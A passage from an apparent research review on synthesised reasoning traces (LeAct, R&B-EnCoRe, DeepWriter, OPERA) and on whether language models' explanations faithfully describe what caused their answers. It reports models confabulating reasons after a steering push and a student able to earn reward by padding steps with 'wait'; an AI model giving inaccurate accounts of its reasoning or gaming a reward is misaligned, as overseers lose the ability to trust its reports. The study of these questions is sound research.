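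4. The student trains on these traces in two formats. In one, it reads the state and learns to write the trace and then the solver's exact probabilities. In the other, it reads the state and the summary and learns to write the trace, which should make its explanations better in the next round.

The standard rises each round, because a trace has to do better than the reasoning of a student that has improved. Yang and colleagues allow for three rounds, but LeAct's published results come from the first or second. When the student plays after training, it is given only the state.

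They compare LeAct with two other ways of learning from the same solver. Direct imitation trains the model to output the solver's probabilities without reasoning. Expert iteration uses forward generation, in which the student writes eight traces without knowing the solver's play, ends each with its own probabilities, and trains on the two whose probabilities are closest to the solver's. It begins from the same cold start as LeAct.

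### Games in which the student saw every state

The measure for two-player games is exploitability, the average amount an opponent could win against a player whose strategy they knew exactly. A perfect solution scores zero. The table gives results for one attempt per state in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, and in three sizes of Leduc, the small poker game.

| Game | States | Cold start | Direct imitation | Expert iteration | LeAct |
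|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 12 cards | 4,032 | 1.351 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Liar's Dice | 24,576 | 0.818 | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.002 |
| Leduc, 40 cards | 47,040 | 1.670 | 0.024 | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| Leduc, 52 cards | 79,872 | 0.687 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.092 |

The solver's answers for all these states were available in training, so the table mostly shows how well each student reproduces what it has learned. On the smallest game, direct imitation does best because the student can memorise 4,000 answers and doesn't need reasons. On the 40-card game, LeAct and direct imitation are too close to separate. On the 52-card game, an opponent can win about a fifth as much against LeAct as against either of the others.

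Direct imitation works with 47,000 states but fails with 80,000, which is odd because a model with eight billion parameters should be able to store 80,000 short answers. A different training schedule might therefore have done better.

Yang and colleagues also report the best of eight attempts at each state, and by this measure LeAct leads on the 40-card game too. But they choose the best attempt by comparing all eight with the solver's answer, which a player can't do during a game.

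### One training run per figure

Each figure in the table comes from a single trained model. Yang and colleagues calculated their error margins by having the same model play three times, so the margins don't show how much results would vary if the model were trained again. They also report each method's best test score across all rounds and passes through the training data, which inflates every method's result, especially if its scores vary widely.

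The scores vary a lot. In a side experiment on the 52-card game, a version of LeAct that kept only one trace per state scored 0.79, 1.09 and 0.49 after its first, second and third passes. Yang and colleagues also reran LeAct on the 40-card game for a different experiment, and its exploitability was 0.157 instead of 0.037, while expert iteration scored 0.443 instead of 0.319. LeAct had the lower exploitability both times, by a factor of about nine in the original run and about three in the rerun. The gap on the 52-card game is probably real, but its fivefold size is very uncertain.

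LeAct also had more resources than expert iteration. Yang and colleagues estimate that, for the 52-card game, a round of LeAct takes 80 hours on a graphics processor and a round of expert iteration takes 24, although they say the two methods need essentially the same amount of computing. LeAct also trains on up to twice as many examples per round, because it uses each trace in both formats.

### States the student hadn't seen

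One test used new states, where memorised answers don't help. The students learned 40-card Leduc using only the ranks 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, then played with 3, 5, 7, 9 and jack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's probabilities and the solver's (lower is better) was 0.716 for LeAct, 2.071 for expert iteration and 2.110 for direct imitation. A divergence of 0.716 means that the student typically gives the solver's moves about half the probability they should have, and 2.071 means about an eighth.

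The student scored 2.462 before this training, so the other two methods taught it almost nothing it could use with new cards. The student trained with LeAct still plays poorly with the new cards, but its advantage makes sense if LeAct's traces contain reasons such as "my card doesn't match the one on the table", which apply to a 7 as much as to a 6.

Flop Hold'em, a shortened version of Texas Hold'em, has around a billion states. Yang and colleagues trained the students on about 80,000 of these states, with an approximate solver as the expert, and tested them on 20,000 others. LeAct's divergence was 0.0019, compared with 0.0053 for expert iteration and 0.0145 for direct imitation. These numbers are small because most states have an obvious answer, such as folding a very weak hand. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without special training, had a divergence of 0.753.

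The trained students then played 50,000 hands against each other. LeAct beat direct imitation by 60 ± 13 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, and expert iteration by 62 ± 28 thousandths. Both wins come to about six big blinds per hundred hands. Yang and colleagues call these margins standard errors in one place and 95% intervals in another. Both wins are clear if the margins are 95% intervals, but if they are standard errors, the true advantage over expert iteration could be as small as seven thousandths.

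Direct imitation also beat expert iteration, by 41 thousandths with a margin of error of 31, even though expert iteration was closer to the solver on the 20,000 test states. Being closer to the solver on average doesn't guarantee winning more chips, perhaps because a few large mistakes matter more than many small ones.

### Stacking cubes

In the cube-stacking test, the experts are instead language models, which can explain their moves but often fail. Yang and colleagues used successful attempts by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which together solved 26 of the 46 tasks. On the other 20, LeAct's student scored 0.578 for the share of cubes in the right place. The cold-start student, which had already trained on the experts' attempts, scored 0.482. Expert iteration lowered the score to 0.436, and direct imitation scored 0.398.

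On the 26 solved tasks, the student's average attempt worsened from 0.545 to 0.353 with LeAct, while the best of its 64 attempts at each task improved from 0.823 to 0.885. LeAct seems to have made the student's attempts more varied, which helps if a robot can try 64 times and keep the best.

This makes the 0.578 hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues describe their progress score as an average over 64 attempts. If it is, the student did far better on tasks that no expert could solve than on tasks with a demonstration, which would be strange. If the figure is instead the best of 64 attempts, it fits the other results, but we can learn little from it about how well a robot would do in a single attempt.

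### Which parts of LeAct matter

To test the scoring, Yang and colleagues took one pool of backward traces for the 40-card game and kept one trace per state, chosen either by delta or at random. Choosing by delta gave better play, and they report that random choice removed LeAct's advantage. This is the closest match to Recon's main comparison, since both start from traces whose writer knew the action and test whether choosing among them helps.

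On the 52-card game, keeping only the highest-scoring trace for each state gave worse results than keeping two or four, which were about equally good. Perhaps the student benefits from seeing more than one line of reasoning, or perhaps high-scoring traces are good but the highest-scoring one is not reliably the best.

The training target matters as much as the traces. Yang and colleagues tested each method with two targets, the expert's action and the student's own action. The table shows exploitability on 40-card Leduc, where lower is better, and the number of cube tasks the student solved at least once in 64 attempts.

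| Method | Training target | Leduc exploitability | Cube tasks solved, of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | | 1.670 | 15 |
| LeAct | Expert's action | 0.157 | 21 |
| LeAct | Student's own action | 1.057 | 14 |
| Expert iteration | Expert's action | 1.028 | 10 |
| Expert iteration | Student's own action | 0.443 | 2 |

The poker results don't really support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the delta score, not the choice of target, explains LeAct's lead. LeAct does worse than ordinary expert iteration when the solver's probabilities aren't the target, and changing the target hurts its performance more than changing the method does. LeAct therefore needs the expert's answers as well as its traces.

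Surprisingly, expert iteration gets worse in poker when its target is the solver's answer. Yang and colleagues argue that its traces lead to the student's own probabilities, so replacing those with the solver's leaves a conclusion that doesn't follow from the reasoning. Recon's end-to-end traces may have failed for the same reason, if a plan to show sympathy was paired with the prime minister's attack. A trace written to explain the expert's action at least fits that action.

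### Teaching a robot what to think about

LeAct chooses between arguments for a move, while R&B-EnCoRe mostly chooses between topics, such as the plan or the visible objects. Ganai and colleagues compared R&B-EnCoRe with a model trained without reasoning, one trained on every topic, and one trained on random mixtures of topics.

| Test | No reasoning | Every topic | Random mixture | R&B-EnCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
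| Simulated arm, object lists only: success | 75.9% | 76.1% | 77.0% | 80.3% |
| Simulated arm, seven topics: success | 75.9% | 78.6% | 76.5% | 79.5% |
| Real arm: success | 53% | 63% | 62% | 80% |
| Driving: collision rate | 0.49% | 0.38% | 0.35% | 0.30% |

In the first test, the only reasoning is a list of objects in the scene. When the task is to put the ketchup in a drawer, a full list also includes a plate and a bowl. Ganai and colleagues measured the share of lists that named only objects relevant to the task, judging relevance from a separate set of plans and movements. The share was 0.03% for full lists, 3.43% for random lists and 25.02% for R&B-EnCoRe. The method learned which objects were relevant from how well the lists predicted the movements, without being told. Three-quarters of its lists still named something irrelevant, and a list could pass while leaving out an object the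 robot needed.

With all seven topics available, R&B-EnCoRe beat the model that reasons about everything by only 0.9 points. Each model made 20 attempts at each of 90 tasks, so that difference could easily be chance. The clearer benefit is shorter reasoning, at 129 tokens per step instead of 257. Slow reasoning can spoil a movement. On the real arm, reasoning about every topic took more than five seconds a step, and objects often slipped from the gripper. R&B-EnCoRe cut the time to about three seconds a step.

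The real arm also gave the largest gain. Each model made 13 attempts at each of nine tasks, and R&B-EnCoRe succeeded in 94 of 117 attempts, compared with 74 for the model trained on every topic. On familiar tasks, each model succeeded in 35 of 39 attempts. With objects that weren't in the training data, such as a toy peacock, R&B-EnCoRe succeeded in 29 of 39 attempts and the other model in 14. The models skipped the reasoning in these trials, so the traces must have helped by changing what the models learned in training.

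For navigation, Ganai and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter model draw paths through photographs for four kinds of traveller, including a four-legged robot and a bicycle. On a scale where 0 is a straight line up the middle and 100 matches the expert's path, the score was 19.6 with every topic and rose to 39.4. The new score is less than halfway to the expert's, though they describe the change as a 101% improvement.

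They also included a useless topic, a subjective description of the weather, to see whether the method would remove it. Each topic started out in about half the traces. The weather ended up in fewer traces than any other topic, but it still appeared in 37% of them.

The driving result is small in absolute terms. R&B-EnCoRe's planned paths would hit something 30 times in 10,000, compared with 38 for the model that reasons about every topic. Leaving out topics at random achieved more than a third of that reduction.

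### Searching for the plan behind a finished text

Stories and essays have no solver, but there are plenty of good ones. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, look for the thinking that would make an existing text least surprising to a language model. Their measure of surprise is perplexity:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x, z)\right),$$

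where $x$ is the request, $y$ the finished text, $|y|$ its length in tokens and $z$ the trace. For a given text, the trace with the lowest perplexity is also the one with the highest forward delta, because both depend only on how probable the text is after the trace.

The search starts with a complete but rough trace. A model rewrites it one segment at a time, proposing several versions of each segment based on the request, the finished text and the rest of the trace. The program tries each version in the trace and keeps the one that gives the finished text the lowest perplexity. The current segment is also a candidate, so the perplexity never rises. The search ends when the perplexity is low enough or after a set number of rounds.

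A trace that summarised the whole story would score very well because it would reveal the plot. The prompts guard against this by forbidding copying from the text. They also ask for phrases like "Hmm, maybe I can..." and "Wait, that's a bit...", so the traces include invented second thoughts.

Wang and colleagues took their texts from a Reddit forum for short stories, out-of-copyright books and public collections of chatbot conversations. For the books, GPT-4o read the opening paragraphs and invented a request that the book might have answered. The search produced 20,000 traces. They trained DeepWriter-8B from the base version of Qwen3-8B on these traces and about 17,000 public examples, mainly in mathematics, coding and science.

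The table gives average scores out of 100 across the six categories of WritingBench, a test of professional and creative writing.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained on the public examples only | 62.7 |
| With traces that skipped the search | 68.0 |
| DeepWriter-8B, with searched traces | 71.8 |
| LongWriter-8B, an earlier open writing model | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 78.7 |

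The search accounts for about four of the nine points that DeepWriter-8B gained over the public examples. The other five came from adding the unsearched traces together with 20,000 good texts. Wang and colleagues didn't train a model on the texts alone, so the traces may have contributed less than the table suggests. Claude 3.7 also judged the writing, and it gave its own the highest score.

### What OPERA adds

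In *OPERA*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that wrote *RORA*, tested DeepWriter-8B against a stronger baseline. Only the model's data was public, so they retrained it from that data and compared it with the standard release of Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason.

| Test | DeepWriter-8B, retrained | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B after OPERA's fine-tuning | Qwen3-8B after OPERA's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
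|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 73.7 ± 0.7 | 75.1 ± 0.6 | 76.6 ± 0.6 | 78.2 ± 0.6 |
| Creative Writing V3 | 62.2 ± 3.2 | 65.3 ± 3.1 | 71.9 ± 2.3 | 72.9 ± 1.8 |
| HelloBench, guided writing | 0.3 ± 21.3 | 37.1 ± 9.7 | 42.0 ± 11.4 | 49.8 ± 9.7 |
| MATH500 | 80.4 | 95.6 | 94.8 | 96.2 |

DeepWriter-8B scored below the standard Qwen3-8B on all four, so the standard model was the better choice for writing. This doesn't mean that DeepWriter's traces did harm, because its training started from the raw model, not the standard one.

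Jiang and colleagues use finished texts differently. Their fine-tuning traces come from a larger model that reasons forward from the request. Whenever the model writes a word such as "wait", the program has it propose several continuations and keeps the one that makes the whole passage most probable. This choice doesn't use the finished text. It favours thoughts that are probable before the finished text is known, as the factor $p(z \mid x)$ does in the importance weight. Wang and colleagues' search includes no equivalent factor.

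The finished text comes in during reinforcement learning, where it supplies the reward. The student makes 16 attempts at each request without seeing the text, and each attempt earns

$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{rank}} + 0.7\tanh\!\left(\frac{n}{2}\right).$$

$R_{\text{rank}}$ is the share of the other 15 attempts that make the finished text less probable than this attempt does. $n$ is the number of steps in the attempt's reasoning that contain a word like "wait" or "but" and make the finished text more probable than it was one step earlier. An attempt that beats 12 of the others and has two such steps scores $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.76 = 0.77$. A third step would add 0.10, and a tenth would add almost nothing, so the student can't raise its score much by rambling.

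The student can still earn reward by adding "wait" to steps that would have helped anyway, because any increase in probability counts, however small. But it can't copy from a text it hasn't seen, so this method avoids most of the leakage that can affect Recon and the search for traces.

The gains are modest. Reinforcement learning added 1.6 points on WritingBench, more than twice the reported deviation, but the changes on the other two writing tests are within the deviation. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the rank and "wait" rewards with marks from a language model judge following a list of criteria, and scores were 1.4 to 6.4 points lower on all four writing tests they compared. This is some reason to prefer probabilities to a judge's marks, which Recon relies on. However, language models also judged the final writing tests.

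### Why people are harder

Recon's results look small next to LeAct's, but the two use different measures and baselines, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Zhu and colleagues won 54.7% of decided comparisons with Qwen3-8B, while LeAct's error on unseen card ranks was a third of expert iteration's. LeAct also trains on tens of thousands of traces, whereas Recon-Select puts eight into a prompt. Two other differences would probably matter even with the same training.

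One difference is the size of the action space. In poker, a program can measure whether a trace moved two or three probabilities slightly closer to the solver's, whereas Recon's score depends on one sampled reply and a judge's assessment of it. A noisier score picks the wrong trace more often.

The other is the quality of the target. A solver supplies the whole mix of moves, so a student that learned it perfectly would have no error left, whereas a person's reply is only one of many they might have given. Suppose a justice could equally well have asked any of ten questions at some point in a hearing. Even a perfect model of the justice, given the justice's real reasoning up to then, would predict the question actually asked only one time in ten, so most comparisons between two methods would be between two wrong predictions.

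Studies of people making simple choices help to separate the two explanations. Survey questions offer only a few options, and shoppers on a web page can take only a limited set of actions. Yet synthesised reasons raised accuracy on Joshi and colleagues' survey questions by at most about five points, and traces raised the accuracy of Lu and colleagues' best shopping model by less than one point. These are imperfect tests because neither group selected traces by whether they reconstructed the action, but a small action space evidently doesn't guarantee a large gain when a model is predicting what a person will do.

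Creative writing has a huge action space and many good stories are possible, so even a much better reasoning trace leaves much of a story undecided. Jiang and colleagues measured how much Qwen3-8B improved when given traces from three stronger models. On difficult general questions scored by Gemini, its result rose from 23.3 to between 46.4 and 51.7, but on creative writing it rose only from 25.7 to between 26.3 and 31.8.

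Running LeAct on a human poker player's recorded bets would be the cleanest way to separate the effects. The player would have as few possible moves as the solver, but would also get tired, hold grudges and sometimes misread the cards.

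## Whether a trace that predicts the action also caused it

If a poker player bets too much late at night, the explanations "I'm angry about losing" and "I'm too tired to count the chips" might predict tomorrow's late bets equally well, and either could be false. Similarly, the traces in Recon and LeAct improve prediction, but they may not describe what caused the actions.

Zhu and colleagues sometimes claim that their traces do more than predict the action. They describe their goal as better approximating the real reasoning, $r^*$. When traces that GPT-5-mini had written and selected also helped Qwen3-8B, they took this as a sign that selection recovers features of the person's own thinking. Elsewhere they make the weaker claim that the traces are useful, which their experiments support, and they list it as a limitation that Recon still works with rationalisations.

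They also write that reasoning should be judged by its "causal consequences". Recon does measure a causal effect on the action model. If that model writes an attack after reading a trace about the party's vote on the hospital money, and an apology after reading one about compassion, the traces caused the difference. But the prime minister never read either trace, so this doesn't show that either one caused what the prime minister did.

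### The one experiment with known reasoning

Zhu and colleagues knew the actor's reasoning in only one experiment, on podcast conversations, where GPT-5-mini stood in for the person. GPT-5-mini's own reasoning made better examples than backward traces, with about 173 wins to 134. They report a p-value of 0.015, which matches a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.03, so the effect is probably real but small.

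They conclude that traces close to the real reasoning lead to better predictions. Trusting Recon's choices as descriptions of a person requires the reverse, that better predictions come from traces close to the real reasoning. The same figures show that this inference is weak. Someone who saw only which of the two predictions was better, and guessed that it came from the genuine reasoning, would be right in 56 of 100 decided cases, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

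That comparison also included the genuine reasoning as one of the two options, whereas Recon-Select chooses only among guesses.

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini's reasoning on record, so they could have tested the reverse inference directly. They could have scored four backward traces for each reply by how well each trace reconstructed it, then checked whether the top-scoring trace was also the closest to the reasoning GPT-5-mini had written. They don't report doing so.

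### Predicting a model's answers in changed cases

With a language model, researchers can change the situation slightly, ask again, and check whether the model's explanation of its first answer helps an observer predict its second.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). The models made yes-or-no judgements about records from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, or whom a car should hit in a moral dilemma, and explained each answer. The researchers then took another record that differed in at most two respects, such as the patient's age, and had five other models predict the original model's answer, once with the explanation and once without it.

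Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the predictors' error that an explanation removes. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, removing 9.55 of the 27.5 points of error, an NSG of 34.7%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with NSGs between 11.0% and 36.5%.

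Mayne and colleagues describe an NSG of 1 as perfect faithfulness. That definition assumes that if an explanation predicts behaviour, it also describes its cause, so a high score can't be evidence that it does. They also ran a control that bears on this assumption, replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question and was explaining its own decision. Gemma 3 and Gemini 3 count as separate families, although Google makes both. If any sensible explanation were enough, the replacement should predict the model's behaviour as well as the original. The table covers the three best models from each family.

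| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation | Other family's as a share of own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

In every family, a model's own explanations were better for predicting its answers than another model's explanations, by more than chance would produce. This meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard for self-knowledge, that a report should beat an observer's guess. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Sonnet cited low pay, a junior post, age and education. When the record was changed so that the employee had been there longer and was better educated, the two models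 disagreed. All five predictors were right when they had the model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

Even so, about nine-tenths of the benefit came from explanations by models that had no part in the decision. A model that writes a trace for Tony Blair is further removed still, since it hasn't made the same decision itself. If an outsider's reasons predict an action nearly as well as the actor's own, good prediction is weak evidence that a particular reason was the actor's.

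Some of the benefit may not come from the reasons in the explanation. Without an explanation, the predictors predicted far too often that the model would change its answer. Where the answer had stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of cases without the explanation and 18.2% with it. An explanation might produce much of this drop just by making the first answer sound well founded. The better predictors made this mistake less often and gained less from the explanation. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, and Qwen3-32B from 65.0% to 76.9%.

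Explanations also misled the predictors, and in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it carried on and four women if it swerved. It chose to carry on, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although under that principle it should have carried on.

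Explanations helped least on these moral dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions of its moral choices clearly worse (−30.4%). Much of what a prime minister says in Parliament resembles the dilemmas more than the diabetes records.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Most explanations that Zhu and colleagues would call rationalisations come after the action. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared step-by-step reasoning that a model wrote before answering with short justifications that it wrote afterwards. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage.

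Hong and Roth also used a program that alters parts of the passage and records how the answer changes, to find the sentence or word with the most influence. They put its findings into a fixed template or had GPT-4o mini rephrase them. The table gives the gain, in percentage points, in the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly over 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
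|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| The program's findings, rephrased | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Genuine reasoning predicted answers far better than justifications written after the fact, but this doesn't show that the reasoning caused the answers. Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers, by 18.2 points on average, and it can't have caused those. It helped because it contained information about the passage. In one case the question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. The reasoning included this fact, and GPT-5-mini correctly switched from a made-up date to predicting that the model would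 decline to answer.

The explanation in the bottom row fails in the opposite way. The program identifies an influential word by changing the passage, so its explanation rests on better causal evidence than anything the models wrote about themselves, but it did not help with prediction. As Davidson pointed out about broken windows, knowing what caused one event needn't help anyone predict the next.

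Reasoning written first doesn't always predict better, either. When Mayne and colleagues compared the Qwen 3 models' private reasoning with the explanations in their answers, the explanations predicted better, although they averaged 135 words and the reasoning 722. The records in that study already listed every relevant fact, so the predictors gained little from seeing a model go through them. They needed to know which facts had mattered, and a short explanation makes that easier to find.

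### Behaviour that nobody expected

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) challenge Mayne and colleagues' result most directly, in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They looked for odd behaviour in answers to real user requests, rather than in routine judgements about records. For each request, they collected 30 answers from the model under study, and Claude Opus 4.6 picked out an unexpected behaviour. Claude then ran 5 to 15 experiments, each time changing the request and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred.

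In one case, a user's program contained a function that takes two numbers, named "max" and "min", and returns a random number. Gemma-3-27B wrongly described the range of possible results in 26 of 30 answers. When Claude renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in 1 of 30. Gemma had followed the range suggested by the names instead of the calculation.

Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim that a certain change would alter the behaviour. They count a claim as true if the change moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the rate moved by no more than 15. The false claims are hard to spot because Claude had thought each one worth testing. A predictor reads the conversation and judges each claim, with or without the model's own explanation of its behaviour.

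Those explanations gave no benefit for either model under study, Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, with any of the five predictors, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained the two models to explain themselves, using the causes that the experiments had supported. The trained explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse. The explanations were specific and confident but often wrong, so they led strong predictors to the wrong answer in cases they would have judged correctly from the conversation alone.

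In a further test, users described a personal dispute and added their own opinion about who was in the wrong. In some cases that opinion had changed the model's verdict, and in others the model would have given the same verdict without it. When asked to explain its verdict, the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, attributed it to the user's opinion in about 1% of both kinds of case before training. After training, it did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of those where it hadn't, so it barely distinguished between them. The larger model did better, attributing its verdict to the opinion in 61% of the cases where it had mattered and 31% of those where it hadn't.

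Karvonen and colleagues suggest that differences between the tasks may be why explanations helped in one study and not in the other, and there are good reasons to agree. A yes-or-no judgement about a patient depends on a short list of facts, and the explanation names the ones that supposedly counted. In a long conversation, almost any detail could matter, and an explanation seldom mentions the one that the experiment changes.

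The choice of cases matters too. Claude selected surprising behaviour, which tends to exclude cases where the obvious reason is the right one. A model that explains itself with the usual reasons for an action, as Nisbett and Wilson think people do, would seem to have insight into its behaviour in the patient cases but not in the surprising ones. Predictor strength probably matters less. Mayne and colleagues' best predictors gained least, which is consistent with an effect of strength, but in the other study even weak predictors gained nothing from the untrained models' explanations.

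One surprising result closely resembles the stocking experiment. Karvonen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B reason before answering a user who asked it to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model chose it in all 30 answers, and its reasoning mentioned what a big hit the show was. When the show was last, the model chose it in only 4 of 30. A trace that cited a liking for big hits would predict the original choice perfectly but usually fail once the show moved to the end of the list.

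### Reading and changing a model's internal state

An explanation drawn from a model's internal state might be more reliable than the model's own account. Karvonen and colleagues tested three ways of reading that state, including natural language autoencoders, which put it into words. Opus 4.8 could consult one of them up to five times before judging each claim, but its judgements were no better with any of the three than when it read the conversation alone.

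The autoencoders' descriptions usually contained both the feature that the experiment changed and the behaviour in question. But for the claims that turned out to be true, only 0.6% of the descriptions stated that one caused the other. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a streamer called xqc. The description of Gemma's internal state mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly inferred that Gemma had thought of a well-known name. "xqc" was the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour.

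To find out whether something in a model's internal state matters, researchers have to change it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small models and four kinds of two-option question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They recorded each model's internal state just before it began to reason, then separately averaged the states that led to "yes" and those that led to "no". The difference between the two averages gave them a direction, and for each new question they measured how closely the model's state aligned with it.

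The measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B, the larger of the two Gemma models.

| Task | Accuracy without written reasoning | Accuracy with it | AUC before any reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
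| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

On the first two tasks, the answer was almost entirely predictable before the model wrote any reasoning, and the reasoning didn't improve accuracy. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, the answer was harder to predict in advance, with AUCs of about 0.7 for the smaller models.

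An answer can be predictable before the model has settled on it. Anyone can predict that a careful person adding 17 and 25 will reach 42, but the person still gets the answer by adding. So, while the model was reasoning, Cox and colleagues also pushed its internal state along the direction they had found. This often reversed the answer, and more often than a push of the same size in a random direction did.

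The reasoning that models gave with their reversed answers is the most instructive result for synthesised traces. In one example, a model correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi implausible. After the push towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded the sentence was plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, the model gave true premises and then an answer that didn't follow from them.

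Here the researchers know what reversed the answer, because they caused the reversal themselves. If someone scored both kinds of reasoning by reconstruction, the trace with the invented fact, "Messi is a basketball player", would score well because it leads straight to the answer. The trace with true premises would score badly because they lead to the other answer. Neither trace mentions the real cause. A fact-checker could catch the mistake about Messi, but couldn't check whether Tony Blair felt irritated.

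Cox and colleagues applied the push to every word the model wrote, including the final answer, so they can't tell how much of the effect went through the reasoning. Random pushes also reversed answers, and strong ones did so up to about half the time, as guessing between two options would. The researchers had little success reversing the answers of the one model they tried that had been trained to reason at length.

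They also took 50 correct answers for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations, no more than 20% of answers changed, so the answers mostly didn't depend on the written reasoning. They then replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that pointed to the other answer. On the anachronism questions, more than half the answers changed for every model.

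The two results are compatible. The models could answer these questions without written reasoning, but a misleading argument could still change their answers. The customer in the cafe might likewise order juice without thinking, and still switch to tea if a friend told her the juice was off. So even if a piece of reasoning *could* change an answer, the model's original reasoning may not have produced it.

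This matters for the experiment in which GPT-5-mini stood in for the person. Zhu and colleagues treat its written reasoning as the true reasoning because the same model wrote it along with the reply. But GPT-5-mini also produces hidden reasoning before its visible output. If the recorded reasoning came from the visible output, as seems likely, the model may already have chosen its reply by then, and the "genuine" traces could be partly rationalisations too. They would still have come from the model that chose the reply, which may be enough to make them better examples.

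### Which tests work on people

Some of these tests need only a record of what an actor did in several situations, while others work only if researchers can run the actor again.

| Test | Language model | Living volunteer | Someone known only from records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the action in a changed case | Yes, with any change | Yes, but never at the same moment twice | Only if the record contains a similar case |
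| Compare with an explanation from someone else who did the same thing | Yes | Yes | Yes, if such a person exists |
| Delete or replace the reasoning | Yes | No | No |
| Change the internal state | Yes, if its internal numbers are available | Only crudely, for instance by distraction | No |

For Blair, this leaves new cases from his own record. Mayne and colleagues found their cases by searching existing records for near matches instead of inventing changes. That method would carry over fairly well, because Blair answered thousands of questions in Parliament, and some resemble each other closely.

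Two of the traces for the invented hospital question, "Her party opposed the hospital money, so I'll make her answer for that" and "She wants to embarrass me, so I'll hit back," both lead to an attack on that occasion, but they predict different replies to other questions. Only the second predicts an attack when a hostile question comes from an MP whose party supported the money, and only the first predicts one when an MP whose party opposed it asks a mild question. A researcher could write down what each trace predicts for such cases before reading the replies, then count how often each trace's predictions were correct.

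For the other control, the researcher would add a trace written for a different prime minister who also attacked when asked about a hospital. If that trace predicted Blair's later replies equally well, the successful predictions would reflect how prime ministers behave under attack and would be no evidence about Blair's own reasons.

A trace that keeps failing such tests is probably wrong, at least as an account of how the person usually thinks. A trace that passes is consistent with what the person did, but other explanations may be too. For example, the prime minister may attack over past votes because an adviser prepares those lines, and this explanation would make the same predictions as the trace about the vote.

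Scoring traces by how well they predict new cases also favours traces that cite lasting habits over those that cite passing causes, such as an aide's note, even when the passing cause produced the action.

Living people allow a stronger test, because researchers can randomly assign the situation each person faces. Suppose an online shop has synthesised traces for its customers' past clicks, and some customers' traces often mention ratings while others' often mention price. The shop could hide the star ratings from a random half of each group. If the traces correctly identify what influences these customers, hiding the ratings should change the first group's choices more than the second's. If both groups react alike, the traces do not capture what distinguishes these customers, however well they reconstructed the past clicks.
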